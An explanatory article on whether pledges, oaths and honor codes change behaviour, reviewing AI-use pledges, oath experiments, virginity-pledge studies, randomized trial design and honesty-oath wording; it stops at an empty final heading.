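# Do ethics pledges and oaths change how people use technology?

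## What pledges, oaths and honor codes are and how they might work

In February 2026, 250,946 people, most of them in India, pledged within a 24-hour period to use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. Guinness World Records' *Most pledges received for an AI responsibility campaign in 24 hours* (2026) lists this total as a record. The pledge has four short statements and touches on safety, privacy, misinformation, bias and inclusion. What should we expect the people who made it to do differently afterwards?

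Promises of this sort have a long history. Witnesses swear to tell the truth, new doctors recite a version of the Hippocratic Oath, and students sign statements that they will not cheat in an exam. Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026), in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, observe that institutions use oaths where they cannot fully specify conduct or constantly monitor it. Much everyday use of technology fits that description, since employers do not read every prompt that staff type into a chatbot and teachers do not watch students do their homework.

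### Four features that tell promises apart

A pledge is a stated promise about one's own future conduct, usually with no penalty for breaking it. An oath is a solemn pledge that people often take when they enter a profession or before they give information. An honor code is a set of rules that members of an institution promise to follow. They often also promise to report others who break the rules. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. Four features separate these types, though the entries below describe typical cases and there are many exceptions.

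| | Who promises | How specific it is | Who sees it | What happens if it is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Any individual | Often a sentence or two of general intent | Perhaps nobody, perhaps everyone the signer tells | Usually nothing |
| Oath | A new professional, or a person about to give information | General duties, or one exact duty such as telling the truth | Those present at the ceremony or hearing | Anything from nothing to prosecution |
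| Honor code | Members of a school or other institution | A list of forbidden acts | Fellow members and staff | A hearing and a penalty |
| Voluntary commitment | A company | Anything from a principle to a dated target | The public | Mostly bad publicity |

The name of a promise is a poor guide to how binding it is. Many British doctors take a solemn oath, but the General Medical Council, which licenses them, neither requires it nor records who has taken it, according to *Public perceptions of the Hippocratic Oath in the U.K. 2023* (Green, 2024). About 70% of UK medical schools use it. Of the 106 adults Green surveyed, 88% believed that their own family doctor had sworn it. In *Use of the Hippocratic or other professional oaths in UK medical schools* (Green, 2017), seven schools said they keep the oath because it marks the passage from student to professional, and four because it adds gravity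 to the occasion.

The home-rental platform Airbnb requires every host and guest to agree to treat others "with respect, and without judgment or bias", a promise most people accept with a tap on a phone. Airbnb's *Elevating our commitment to non-discrimination and human rights* reports that more than 1.5 million people have been banned for declining. Catching someone who accepts the pledge and then discriminates is a separate and harder task. Unlike the Hippocratic Oath in Britain, which doctors need not take to practise, people must accept this one-sentence pledge to use the service.

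### How a promise could change conduct

In the standard economic account of wrongdoing, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968, people weigh what they gain from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment. On this account, a promise that changes neither the gain nor the punishment should not affect behaviour. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Integrity Pledges Improve Financial Reporting?* (2023) contrasts this prediction with findings from behavioural economics that oaths can remind people of their profession's code. Reminding people is one of several ways a promise might affect behaviour.

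The simplest way a pledge can work is that people learn a rule from it. An employee who signs a workplace AI pledge may learn only then that pasting a client's medical file into a public chatbot breaks company policy. A pledge that works this way can help only people who did not already know the rule.

Others know the rule but are not thinking of it when they are tempted to break it. A sentence above the "submit" button of an online quiz, asking students to promise that the answers are their own, reminds them of the rule at the right moment. A pledge they signed at the start of the year is probably no longer on their minds by the exam.

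Pledges might also work through self-image. According to the self-concept maintenance theory that Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed in 2008, people want to gain from cheating but also want to keep thinking of themselves as honest, so they cheat only a little. How much they cheat depends on how easily they can describe the act as something else and how much attention they pay to their own standards. A promise could remind them of those standards and make cheating harder to excuse. For example, someone who has promised to report only the problems they solved could not as easily dismiss adding an extra one as "rounding up".

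*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that involved no pledge but shows how much room for excuses can matter. Participants were paid according to the die rolls they reported, up to six cents a roll. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine did the reporting, about 75% were honest if they had to specify the number it should report for each roll, and about 15% were honest if they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Those who turned the dial towards profit could cheat without stating a lie. A pledge about AI use that covers only what signers write themselves would not rule out this kind of cheating.

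The evidence for moral reminders is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. FORRT's *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed attempt to repeat the 2008 paper's result on these reminders. Across 19 replications with 4,674 people, those who had a chance to cheat claimed 0.11 more solved puzzles after a moral reminder than after a neutral one. The difference is tiny and the opposite of what the theory predicts, and its margin of error includes zero. This counts against the idea that thinking about morality is enough to make people honest, but leaves open whether a promise, which commits the person to something, does more.

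A pledge can affect a signer's reputation only if other people know about it. Participants in the Indian campaign received a digital badge, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Guinness Record Marks India’s AI Resolve* (2026). A signer who shows the badge on a professional profile gives colleagues a standard to hold them to. The signer then has more to lose if caught passing off a chatbot's report as their own, but colleagues usually cannot see how a signer uses a chatbot.

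People also like their actions to match what they have said, even when nobody else is keeping track. A phone user who sets a daily limit for a video app can override it with one tap, but doing so contradicts what they said they would do. This should work only if the person really made the promise. *Why a Simple Promise Makes People More Honest*, from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes an experiment in which promising improved honesty when people actively chose to promise. Honesty did not improve when "Yes" was already selected for them, as it is in many technology pledges.

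Finally, a signature can expose the signer to sanctions, or draw attention to sanctions that already exist. The British tax authority tested a declaration that businesses had to make before filling in a digital value-added tax return. The declaration warned of financial penalties and prosecution for false information. *Honesty pledges*, by Peer, Mazar and colleagues, reports that the authority credited the year-long randomized trial with £200 million in extra revenue, for a one-off cost of £8,000. Because the declaration combined a promise with a threat, the trial cannot show which of them influenced taxpayers.

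### How a promise could do nothing, or do harm

Many people can sign a pledge without any of them changing their behavior. If only people who already behave well agree to sign, signers will behave better than non-signers even if the pledge has no effect on them. Researchers call this a selection effect. A platform may still benefit from turning away people who refuse to sign, as Airbnb does, but in that case the pledge filters users rather than changing how they behave.

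A pledge can also fail because it is vague. It is hard to name an act that would clearly break the Indian pledge's promise to "create a positive change in real life". Someone who uses AI to write fake product reviews could sign it and feel no contradiction. Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, an article on a test of 21 honesty oaths, suggests that naming the exact conduct makes it harder to "wriggle out" without damage to one's self-image, as self-concept maintenance would predict.

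Pledges can also do harm. People who sign one may feel they have already done a good deed and so feel freer to cut corners later, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Asking people to sign can also suggest that misconduct is common. In an exam study that Peer and colleagues discuss, students who signed a no-cheating declaration cheated more by the researchers' estimate, possibly for this reason. Finally, an institution may rely on signatures instead of checking. Peer and colleagues warn that using declarations in place of audits gives people an opportunity to make false claims. A company that replaced its review of AI-written code with a staff pledge would be taking that risk.

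### Reading the numbers

To find out which of these things happens, researchers need to compare people who promised with similar people who did not. For example, they could toss a coin for each of 200 students to decide who signs a pledge before an online quiz. This process, called randomization, makes the two groups alike on average in honesty, ability and everything else, so a later difference between them comes from either the pledge or luck. Differences due to luck tend to be smaller when the groups are larger.

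Suppose that 30% of non-signers cheat, compared with 25% of signers. The difference is five percentage points. It is also a one-sixth reduction in cheating, which sounds more impressive. Now suppose that non-signers overstate their number of correct answers by 4.0 on average and signers by 3.6, and that individual overstatements typically differ from their group's average by about 2. Dividing the difference of 0.4 by that spread of 2 gives a standardized effect of 0.2, written as *d* or *g*, which is small by convention. Standardized effects let readers compare studies that measured cheating in different units.

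From a random sample of 750,000 US reservation requests in 2021, Airbnb calculated that guests perceived to be Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time and guests perceived to be white 94.1%, a gap of 2.7 percentage points. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) gives a gap of 1.4 points for 2023, so the gap shrank by 1.3 points, or nearly half. This change cannot be credited to Airbnb's non-discrimination pledge, because every user had to accept it in both years and there was no comparison group. Airbnb itself points to product changes, such as letting more guests book without waiting for a host's approval.

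### An experiment on why oaths work

Kingsuwankul and colleagues designed a laboratory game to separate some of these routes. They recruited 757 participants in Lyon, mostly engineering and business students. In each round, an "advisor" privately saw three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and was instructed to announce the number of stars to an "investor". The investor then decided whether to stake 100 tokens. If the investor did, the computer drew one of the three cards, and the investor ended up with 300 tokens for a star or 30 for a blank. The advisor received 230 tokens whenever the investor invested and 30 otherwise, whatever the cards showed. Persuading an investor to invest therefore earned the advisor an extra 200 tokens, worth eight euros if the computer later picked that round for payment. The game lasted 18 rounds, and pairs changed at random.

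The game allows two kinds of lie. An advisor who announces three stars after seeing fewer tells a detectable lie, because a blank card will expose it. An advisor who sees one star and announces two tells a deniable lie, because a blank card could be bad luck.

One group of advisors took no oath. Advisors in the "public oath" group had to type an oath, on their honor, to behave honestly and always tell the truth, and the investors knew about it. Advisors in the "private oath" group typed the same words but knew that the investors were unaware of the oath. Another group swore privately under a payment procedure that kept the experimenters from linking advisors' choices to their identities.

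| | No oath | Private oath | Public oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisors who told the truth in every round | 9.2% | 39.7% | 74.0% |
| Untrue announcements, all advisors | 52.3% | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| Detectable lies, as a share of chances to tell one (advisors who lied at least once) | 27.8% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| Deniable lies, as a share of chances to tell one (advisors who lied at least once) | 63.2% | 62.8% | 53.2% |

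The private oath raised the share of fully truthful advisors by about 30 percentage points. Information and penalties cannot explain this, since all advisors had the same instruction to report truthfully and breaking the oath carried no penalty. Reputation with the investors cannot explain it either. Fear of the experimenters' judgment seems not to have mattered, because 38.7% of advisors in the anonymous group were fully truthful, almost the same as in the ordinary private group. The remaining explanations are self-image, the wish to be consistent, and perhaps the reminder of typing out the rule just before playing. The design does not separate the effect of that reminder from the effect of the promise. Making the oath public raised the share by another 34 points.

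People who broke their oath gave up many plain lies but kept telling ambiguous ones, which they could deny. The rate of ambiguous lies did not rise to compensate. It was unchanged under the private oath, and its drop under the public oath was within the range of chance. Their restraint cost them money, because investors in the private-oath group backed 89.5% of three-star announcements but only 72.6% of two-star ones.

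Kingsuwankul and colleagues sum up the pattern as a cost of lying under oath:

cost = α + β × D

α is the penalty for breaking the promise at all, and it is higher when the oath is public. D is 1 if the lie is detectable and 0 if it is deniable, so β is an extra penalty for detectable lies. The chance of exposure hardly mattered. Advisors under the private oath claimed three stars 15.5% of the time when they had none and a blank card was certain, and 18.5% of the time when they had two and would probably get away with it. Kingsuwankul and colleagues conclude that oath-breakers were avoiding proof of their own dishonesty, even proof that only they could recognise.

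That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall rise in honesty. The coin toss made the full groups comparable, but not necessarily the liars within them. Only about 20 of the 77 advisors in the public group ever lied. These were the people the oath failed to stop, so they may have differed from the liars in the no-oath group from the start. Kingsuwankul and colleagues consider whether shifts between types of liar could produce the same figures, and argue that the shifts would have to offset each other implausibly well.

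The oath itself had less effect on the investors. In the first round, knowing about it raised investment after a three-star claim from 78.9% to 95.3%, but made no difference after a two-star claim, when an advisor could blame a bad result on luck. Other investors knew about the oath but received announcements selected to be as dishonest as those of the no-oath group, and their trust collapsed over the session. Investors who had never heard of the oath but dealt with honest advisors came to trust them fully.

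The 65-point jump from no oath to public oath is unlikely to carry over to a mass pledge about AI. Advisors swore the oath minutes before they played, its rule exactly fitted the one decision they faced, and only a few euros were at stake. The result is large even for a laboratory study. Among the earlier experiments that Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023) list in *Why do oaths work?*, a compulsory oath cut the share of liars in one deception game from 42% to 20%, and a test of honesty in reporting assets found no effect. It is also harder to make an oath widely known outside the laboratory. Kingsuwankul and colleagues note that Dutch law has required bank employees to swear an oath since 2015, yet only 53.5% of the Dutch residents they surveyed were sure, or thought it likely, that such an oath existed.

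## How to tell whether a pledge changed behaviour

Suppose a company wants its staff to stop pasting client records into public chatbots, and drafts a pledge for them to sign. To learn whether the pledge works, the company would have to do five things, in this order:

1. Name one act that someone can observe. "Using AI responsibly" will not do. "Pasting a client record into a public chatbot" will, if the company's network software can log it.
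2. Measure how common the act is without the pledge. If only 3% of staff do it, no pledge can lower the rate by more than three percentage points.
3. Choose at random which employees to ask for a pledge.
4. Count the act itself, for everyone in both groups, instead of asking people what they did.
5. Count again some months later, since a promise may wear off.

The third step can also separate the effect of a promise from the effect of the reminder that comes with it, which the Lyon oath experiment did not do. Some employees would read the rule and promise to keep it, others would only read it, and the rest would see nothing. If those who promised paste as many records as those who only read the rule, the promise had no effect beyond the reminder.

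Researchers studying virginity pledges in the United States could not take all five steps, and their main studies reached different answers. These studies used large national surveys and careful statistics, but the researchers could not choose at random who pledged.

### Early studies of virginity pledges

In 1993 a movement sponsored by the Southern Baptist Church began asking teenagers to pledge publicly that they would not have sex before marriage. More than 2.5 million had done so by the time of the main early study, *Promising the Future* (Bearman and Brückner, 2001). It used data from the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health (Add Health), which interviewed students in grades 7 to 12 in 1995 and most of them again in 1996. Among 5,679 white, Asian and Hispanic teenagers, pledgers started having sex at a rate 34% lower than that of non-pledgers of the same age. Among 997 Black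 teenagers, the pledge made no significant difference.

The 34% figure is statistically adjusted for about twenty characteristics, including religiosity. The adjustment estimates how much each characteristic affects the timing of sex and subtracts that effect. This works poorly when pledgers and non-pledgers are very different. If few non-pledgers are as religious as the typical pledger, the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

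In *Patient Teenagers?*, the health-policy researcher Janet Rosenbaum (2009) used the same survey to compare people who later took a pledge with people who didn't. She started with 3,440 respondents aged 15 or over who in 1995 had neither had sex nor taken a pledge. A year later, 289 of them said they had signed one. These 289 had already answered differently from the rest in 1995, before the pledge could have influenced them.

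| Answer in 1995 | Later pledged (289) | Did not pledge (3,151) | Matched non-pledgers (645) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to church at least weekly | 64.0% | 36.1% | 62.4% |
| Would feel guilty after having sex | 64.0% | 44.0% | 64.5% |
| Was a born-again Christian | 40.8% | 19.0% | 38.9% |
| Expected sex to be a pleasure | 27.0% | 38.1% | 26.0% |

This is a selection effect: teenagers like these would probably have waited longer even without a pledge.

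The last column shows Rosenbaum's remedy. For each pledger, she looked for up to three non-pledgers who had given the same answers about guilt and about weekly attendance at church or a youth group. She also used every teenager's 1995 answers to estimate their probability of pledging, called a propensity score, and chose non-pledgers with scores close to the pledger's. After matching, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the 128 characteristics she checked.

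She then compared the two groups in 2001, five years after the pledge. By then 72.7% of pledgers and 76.2% of their matches had had sex. The average age at first sex was 21.2 for pledgers and 20.7 for matches, a difference that could be due to chance. Urine tests for three sexually transmitted infections found no significant difference either. But among unmarried people who had had sex, 23.9% of pledgers had always used a condom in the past year, compared with 34.5% of matches. 82% of the pledgers said they had never taken a pledge.

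Rosenbaum also found that pledgers had 0.11 fewer sexual partners in the past year, but that difference could be due to chance. She compared 32 outcomes, and at the usual threshold about one in twenty comparisons will look significant by chance. Evaluators who name in advance the single act they will measure cannot pick out a lucky result afterwards. The gap in condom use is harder to dismiss as chance, because it was about ten points on several measures of how often people used condoms.

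### A later study that disagreed

Martino, Elliott and colleagues (2008), in *Virginity Pledges Among the Willing*, also tried to compare pledgers with similar non-pledgers, and still found a delay. They surveyed 12- to 17-year-olds by telephone in 2001 and interviewed them again one and three years later. They weighted the non-pledgers instead of picking matches. Each non-pledger counts as *p*/(1 − *p*) people, where *p* is that person's estimated probability of pledging. Someone with an 80% chance of pledging counts as four people, and someone with a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person.

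Within three years, 33.6% of pledgers had started having sex. Martino and colleagues estimate that 42.4% of similar teenagers would have done so without the pledge, an effect of 8.8 percentage points. With ordinary adjustment and no weighting, the gap was almost three times as large. By these estimates, selection explains most of the apparent effect, even in the study more favourable to pledges.

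In a newspaper commentary, RAND's *Virginity Pledges Work for Some Teens* (2009), Martino argued that his study and Rosenbaum's could both be right. He noted that his followed teenagers for three years and Rosenbaum's for five, so a pledge might delay sex through the teenage years but make no difference by the early twenties. This is plausible, and a good reason to measure more than once. He also suggested that pledges work best on younger teenagers, whom Rosenbaum left out. That explanation is less convincing, because the 2001 study, as Martino and colleagues summarise it, found a delay among 16- and 17-year-olds but mixed results among those under 16.

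The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. Rosenbaum found that the share who had had sex was 3.6 points lower among pledgers, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.6 points lower to 2.4 points higher. This interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with her data, and it includes a reduction of 8.8 points.

### Why matching is weaker than randomizing

Matching and weighting can balance only what a survey asked about. Two girls might give identical answers in 1995, but over the following year one falls for a classmate and the other decides she wants no boyfriend until college. The second girl is then more likely to sign a pledge and more likely to wait. A researcher who matches the two will attribute the delay to the pledge, when her decision caused it. Randomizing whom to ask to pledge would balance even unmeasured differences like this one.

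This problem is more serious for Martino and colleagues, since a hidden resolve to wait would produce the delay they found. They acknowledge that they may have missed important characteristics. Rosenbaum argues that her result is safer, because hidden differences could mask a real benefit only if pledgers were otherwise *less* inclined to abstain than their matches. That seems right, but errors about who had pledged could also hide an effect. Her non-pledger group included teenagers who had taken a pledge and disowned it before the 1996 interview, and 8.7% of the matched non-pledgers reported a pledge by 2001.

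### What people say and what they do

Rosenbaum (2006), in *Reborn a virgin*, compared teenagers' answers to the Add Health survey in 1995 and 1996. Of those who reported a virginity pledge in 1995, 53% denied it in 1996. Those who had started having sex in between were about three times as likely to deny it. Of the teenagers who said in 1995 that they had had sex and then took a pledge, 28% said in 1996 that they never had.

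Both habits make the pledge look more effective than it was. If researchers group people by what they say at the end, many who broke the pledge are counted as non-pledgers, which raises that group's rate of sex, and some of the remaining pledgers falsely claim to be virgins. Add Health tried to reduce embarrassment by having teenagers hear the sensitive questions through earphones and type their answers into a laptop, so that no interviewer or parent could listen, but they still changed their stories. An employee who has signed a pledge about client records has a similar motive to forget a lapse, so a staff survey is likely to miss lapses that a network log would record.

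Attitudes can also mislead, because a programme can change them without changing behaviour. The US Congress authorized a randomized evaluation of four programmes that taught abstinence to schoolchildren. After one year, children in the programmes supported abstinence more than those in the control group, according to *First-Year Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs* (Maynard, Trenholm and colleagues). *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs* (Trenholm, Devaney and colleagues, 2007) reported a survey of 2,057 of the children four to six years after they enrolled. In both groups, 49% said they had never had sex.

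These programmes were courses of more than 50 hours, so we can't infer from the trial what a pledge would do. The trial does show why a control group matters. Trenholm and colleagues note that teenage sexual activity had been falling across the country for 15 years. A school that introduced a programme during that time and compared its older students with those of a few years earlier could easily have seen a fall and wrongly credited the programme. If the school had instead followed the same students as they grew up, it would have seen a rise and could have wrongly blamed the programme, because more of them have sex each year whatever they learn in class.

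### Being asked to pledge and pledging

An organization can choose at random whom to ask, but it usually cannot make people sign. Suppose a company picks 400 employees, asks 200 of them at random to pledge, and leaves the other 200 alone. Of the 200 it asks, 120 sign and 80 refuse. Suppose also that the people willing to sign were already more careful than the others, and that the pledge makes them a little more careful.

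| | Employees | Pasted a client record | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, signed | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| Asked, refused | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| Everyone asked | 200 | 54 | 27% |
| Not asked | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The effect of being asked to take the pledge is three percentage points, the difference between the last two rows. If the company is deciding whether to send the request to all its staff, it needs this figure, because some of them will also refuse.

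The effect of pledging is the change in behaviour among the people who signed, who make up 60% of those asked. If being asked had no effect on the people who refused, the signers account for the whole three-point difference. Dividing 3 by 0.6 gives an effect of five percentage points, which means 15% of signers pasted a record, compared with 20% if they had not pledged. This estimate would be wrong if the request also changed how refusers behaved, which it might do by reminding them of the rule or annoying them.

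Comparing signers with refusers overstates the pledge's effect. A manager who saw rates of 15% among signers and 45% among refusers might wrongly announce that the pledge had cut the problem by two-thirds. That 30-point gap is six times the effect of pledging and ten times the effect of being asked to pledge, and nearly all of it existed before anyone signed. Neither effect predicts what would happen if the company made the pledge compulsory, because no refuser in the trial was forced to sign. Martino and colleagues doubt that a coerced virginity pledge would do much.

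The abstinence trial had the same problem. In Miami, 35% of the girls who won a place in an elective class by lottery did not take it up, and in Milwaukee up to 43% of the children offered an after-school programme never attended. Trenholm and colleagues therefore calculated the effects twice, once for everyone offered a place and once for those who took part. The second calculation increases the margin of error along with the estimate, so if chance could explain the first result, it could also explain the second.

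### How many people a trial needs

A properly randomized trial can still miss a pledge's effect if the trial is too small. Researchers usually set a significance level and a power before starting. A 5% significance level means that if the pledge does nothing, the trial has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an effect. Power of 80% means that if the pledge has an effect of the size they are looking for, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it.

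Let *p*₁ be the share of people who cheat without the pledge, *p*₂ the share who cheat after being asked to take it, and *p̄* the average of the two. The number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The square roots measure how much the results would vary by chance.

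If a pledge lowers cheating from 31.3% to 18.5%, the average rate is 0.249, and the two terms in the square brackets are 1.199 and 0.509. The square of their sum is 2.917. Dividing that by the square of the difference in rates (0.128², or 0.01638) gives about 178 people per group. A weaker pledge that lowers cheating from 31.3% to 27.5% needs about 2,260 people per group, because the numerator changes little while the denominator shrinks to 0.038². These rates come from an online tax game with 21,506 players, described in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*.

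If researchers recruit 178 people per group, hoping for the stronger effect, but the pledge really has the weaker one, they will detect it only about one time in eight. Even if their estimate equals the true effect, a fall of 3.8 points, the confidence interval will run from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 6. They could accurately report that they found no significant effect, but not that the pledge does not work.

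Something like this may have happened at the Miami site, where 48% of girls in the programme group said they had not had sex in the past year, against 43% in the control group. The groups contained 275 and 205 girls, but by the formula, each would need about 1,560 to detect a five-point difference reliably. Trenholm and colleagues correctly say that they could not rule out modest effects at single sites.

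A trial needs even more people when some refuse to sign, because refusals shrink the average effect of asking. If the stronger pledge works only on signers and half of those asked sign, the fall is 6.4 points and the trial needs about 770 people per group instead of 178. Rare acts also require larger trials. A trial can detect a pledge that halves cheating from 40% to 20% with 82 people per group, but it needs about 1,140 per group to detect one that halves cheating from 4% to 2%.

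The third problem is that people influence each other. Bearman and Brückner found that pledging delayed sex only in schools where some students, but not too many, had pledged. They suggest that the pledge worked because it set students apart as a minority, and stopped working once it became normal. If workplace pledges work at all similarly, asking half of an office to pledge will not show what would happen if the company asked everyone. The company could instead choose whole offices at random, but colleagues tend to behave alike, so it would need more people than the sample-size formula gives.

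### A checklist for claims that a pledge worked

Evaluators sometimes count pledges instead of measuring behaviour. According to Rosenbaum, the US government judged abstinence programmes successful if they produced many pledgers, whatever those pledgers did afterwards. The table starts with pledge counts and ends with the strongest evidence.

| Evidence offered | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Number of signatures | What act was the pledge meant to change, and did anyone measure it? Without that, the number shows only how many people were willing to sign. |
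| Signers' own reports | Would a signer be embarrassed to admit a lapse? Do logs, tests or other records agree with the answers? |
| Figures from before and after | What else changed in that time? What happened to similar people whom nobody asked to pledge? |
| Signers compared with non-signers | How did the two groups differ before the pledge? If researchers matched them, what might the matching have missed? |
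| Randomized comparison | Did it count everyone who was asked, including refusers? How long after signing did it measure the act? If it found nothing, how large an effect could it have missed? |

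## Choosing the words of a pledge

Most randomized tests of honesty promises compare a single wording with no promise. The meta-analysis *Committed (dis)honesty* (2024) averaged the results of such tests, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Oaths and pledges raised honesty by 0.27 standard deviations (g = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.36). If honesty scores follow a bell curve, someone who has taken an oath will behave more honestly than someone who hasn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if oaths have no effect.

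The true average is probably smaller. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports that the figure is based on 124 effects and drops to 0.14 under the harshest correction for publication bias. That would lower the 58% to 54%.

Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none. Suppose ten teams test the same weak oath on small groups. By luck, two of them see a large effect and publish, while the other eight don't publish. Anyone who averages the published studies will think the oath is strong. Statisticians look for signs of missing studies, such as a shortage of small studies that found little or no effect, and estimate what the average would be with those studies included. Their methods rely on different assumptions, so they give different answers.

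There is good reason to think that results in honesty research have been selectively reported. *Committed Dishonesty*, an early version of the meta-analysis by Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.32 in published oath studies and 0.08 in unpublished ones, though the second figure has a very wide margin of error. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) collected 286 results from 99 articles on dishonesty of all kinds. About two-thirds of the results were statistically significant, but Bartoš's model estimates that about 8% would have been significant if researchers had reported every test they ran. The articles all date from before 2019, and practice may have improved since.

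Researchers can avoid the problem by publicly recording a study's plan before collecting data, then reporting the result whatever it is. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2023) did this in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* for seven online experiments with 7,566 people in the UK, the US and Mexico. A general promise to give true information had an effect of about d = 0.13, close to the corrected average.

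### Promises made by people who work together

Loyalty to other people seems to reduce honesty. *Committed (dis)honesty* found that people behaved less honestly when they felt committed to a partner or group (g = −0.17), for example because they shared the winnings. The signers' wish to help each other may therefore weaken the effect of a pledge for a sales team or a group of students.

In the last of the seven experiments, people rolled dice in private and earned money only when they reported two matching numbers, which honest players would do about 17% of the time. People playing alone reported matches 32% of the time without an oath and 27% with one. In pairs, where each partner rolled one die, the figures were 37% and 36%. The oath made almost no difference to the pairs, but in about half of them only one partner had sworn it, so the experiment did not fairly test a promise made by a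 whole team.

### Twenty-one wordings in one game

Pooled studies are a poor guide to wording because they also differ in their tasks, rewards and participants. Zickfeld and colleagues kept these the same and varied the words. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, the journal version of their study, is the source of the cheating rates in the sample-size example above.

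The team began with a plain oath and 98 suggestions from 44 researchers for improving it. After removing duplicates, they rated the remaining 63 for likely effect and ease of use, and narrowed them to 20. They randomly assigned 21,506 people in the UK and the US to the plain oath, one of the 20 variants or no oath, with roughly 1,000 in each group.

Participants first earned some money by sorting numbers into odd and even. They had four rounds of 30 seconds and received a penny for every second left on the clock. Then they typed in how much they had earned and paid 35% of that figure in tax, which went to the British or American Red Cross. The payment rule was

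bonus = actual income − 0.35 × reported income

Someone who earned £1 therefore kept 65p by reporting it honestly and the full £1 by reporting nothing. Lying carried no penalty. The researchers knew what everyone had earned, so they could measure each person's lie exactly, which was not possible in the dice experiments.

Their main measure was tax compliance, the share of actual income that a person reported. It averaged 82.3% without an oath and 86.2% across all the oaths, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (d = 0.09). Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised compliance after the team corrected for the number of comparisons.

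| Wording | People who underreported | People who reported no income | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oath | 31.3% | 9.4% | 82.3% |
| General: "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study" | 27.5% | 8.4% | 85.0% |
| Exact report: the general oath, but about honesty "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 18.5% | 4.8% | 89.7% |
| Rule: "I understand that misreporting is forbidden in this study", then the general oath | 21.5% | 4.8% | 89.4% |
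| Honor: the general oath, but sworn "upon my honor" | 28.1% | 7.2% | 84.5% |
| Character: "I am an honest person", then the general oath | 27.8% | 7.7% | 84.7% |
| Trust: "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens", then the general oath | 28.8% | 9.5% | 82.7% |

The oath that named the exact report worked best, cutting the share of people who cheated by nearly 13 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the general oath. Other successful oaths included one that described dishonest reporting as a fraudulent way of getting money and one that said it would reduce the money going to the Red Cross. Appeals to empathy, community and the avoidance of guilt had no significant effect.

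### Why naming the act may work

A participant who earned 60p and is thinking of reporting 40p could still feel that she had more or less kept the general oath, which covers "information in this study", because she has answered every other question truthfully. If she has promised to be honest about her final income, the lie breaks that promise directly. Self-concept maintenance theory would explain the result this way, and Zickfeld and colleagues cite earlier findings that specific rules restrain dishonesty better than general ones.

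Swearing on one's honor makes a promise more solemn but no clearer. "I am an honest person" describes the signer, and someone who withholds a few pence can still believe it. The trust oath appeals to fellow citizens who will never learn what the participant reported. IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* suggests reserving appeals to self-image and social concern for public declarations. That would fit the Lyon experiment, where advisors lied less when the other player knew about their oath, but the tax game did not test a public oath.

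Clarity is only one possible explanation. People who read "Misreporting is forbidden" learned of a rule that the no-oath group never saw, and some may have taken it as a hint that someone would check. Like the Lyon experiment, the study had no group that read the same words without promising anything, so the differences between the oaths may come from reading the words rather than from promising.

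Some participants may also have misreported their income by mistake. They saw their earnings on the page before the tax report but had to type the figure from memory. The researchers excluded 720 people who reported more than they had earned. Overreporting lost these people money, so most of them had probably misremembered. Others must have underreported by mistake and been counted as cheats. An oath that mentions "my final income" might reduce such mistakes by telling people which number to remember. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the oath also halved the share of people who reported no income, and few people would forget that they had earned anything.

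### Retyping the oath and moving it closer to the act

Half of the people who received an oath had to tick a box beside it, and the other half had to retype it from an image, to prevent copying and pasting. Average compliance was 85.8% for ticking and 86.7% for retyping, a difference that chance could explain.

Retyping seemed to help the best oath, with 92.4% compliance when people retyped it and 86.9% when they ticked a box. Zickfeld and colleagues put the oath's gain over no oath at 12.6 points with retyping and 5.0 with ticking, but that contrast is probably too large. The no-oath group had nothing to retype or tick, yet the results split it the same way, and a chance difference of 2.4 points between its halves makes retyping look better. An overall test also found no clear sign that retyping helps some oaths more than others. Peer and colleagues provide some independent support for retyping.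 In their four experiments, copying out a pledge often reduced cheating, while reading it and agreeing mostly did not. Their pledge was also specific, as people promised to claim a puzzle only after carefully checking their solution.

The researchers also varied when people took the oath. Compliance was 87.4% when people took it just before reporting their income and 85.0% when they took it before the sorting task. The difference is statistically significant but smaller than the roughly five points the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth caring about.

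| | Oath before the sorting task | Oath just before the report |
|---|---|---|
| General oath | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Oath naming the exact report | 88.6% | 90.8% |

Compliance was about 82% without an oath, so the general oath had almost no effect when people took it early. The specific oath kept most of its effect. Perhaps people are more likely to remember a promise when they act if it names the act than if it refers only to "honest information". This is a guess based on groups of about 500 people, and the study found no reliable difference between the oaths in how much timing mattered. People also took the early oath only a few minutes before the report.

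### How large the gain really was

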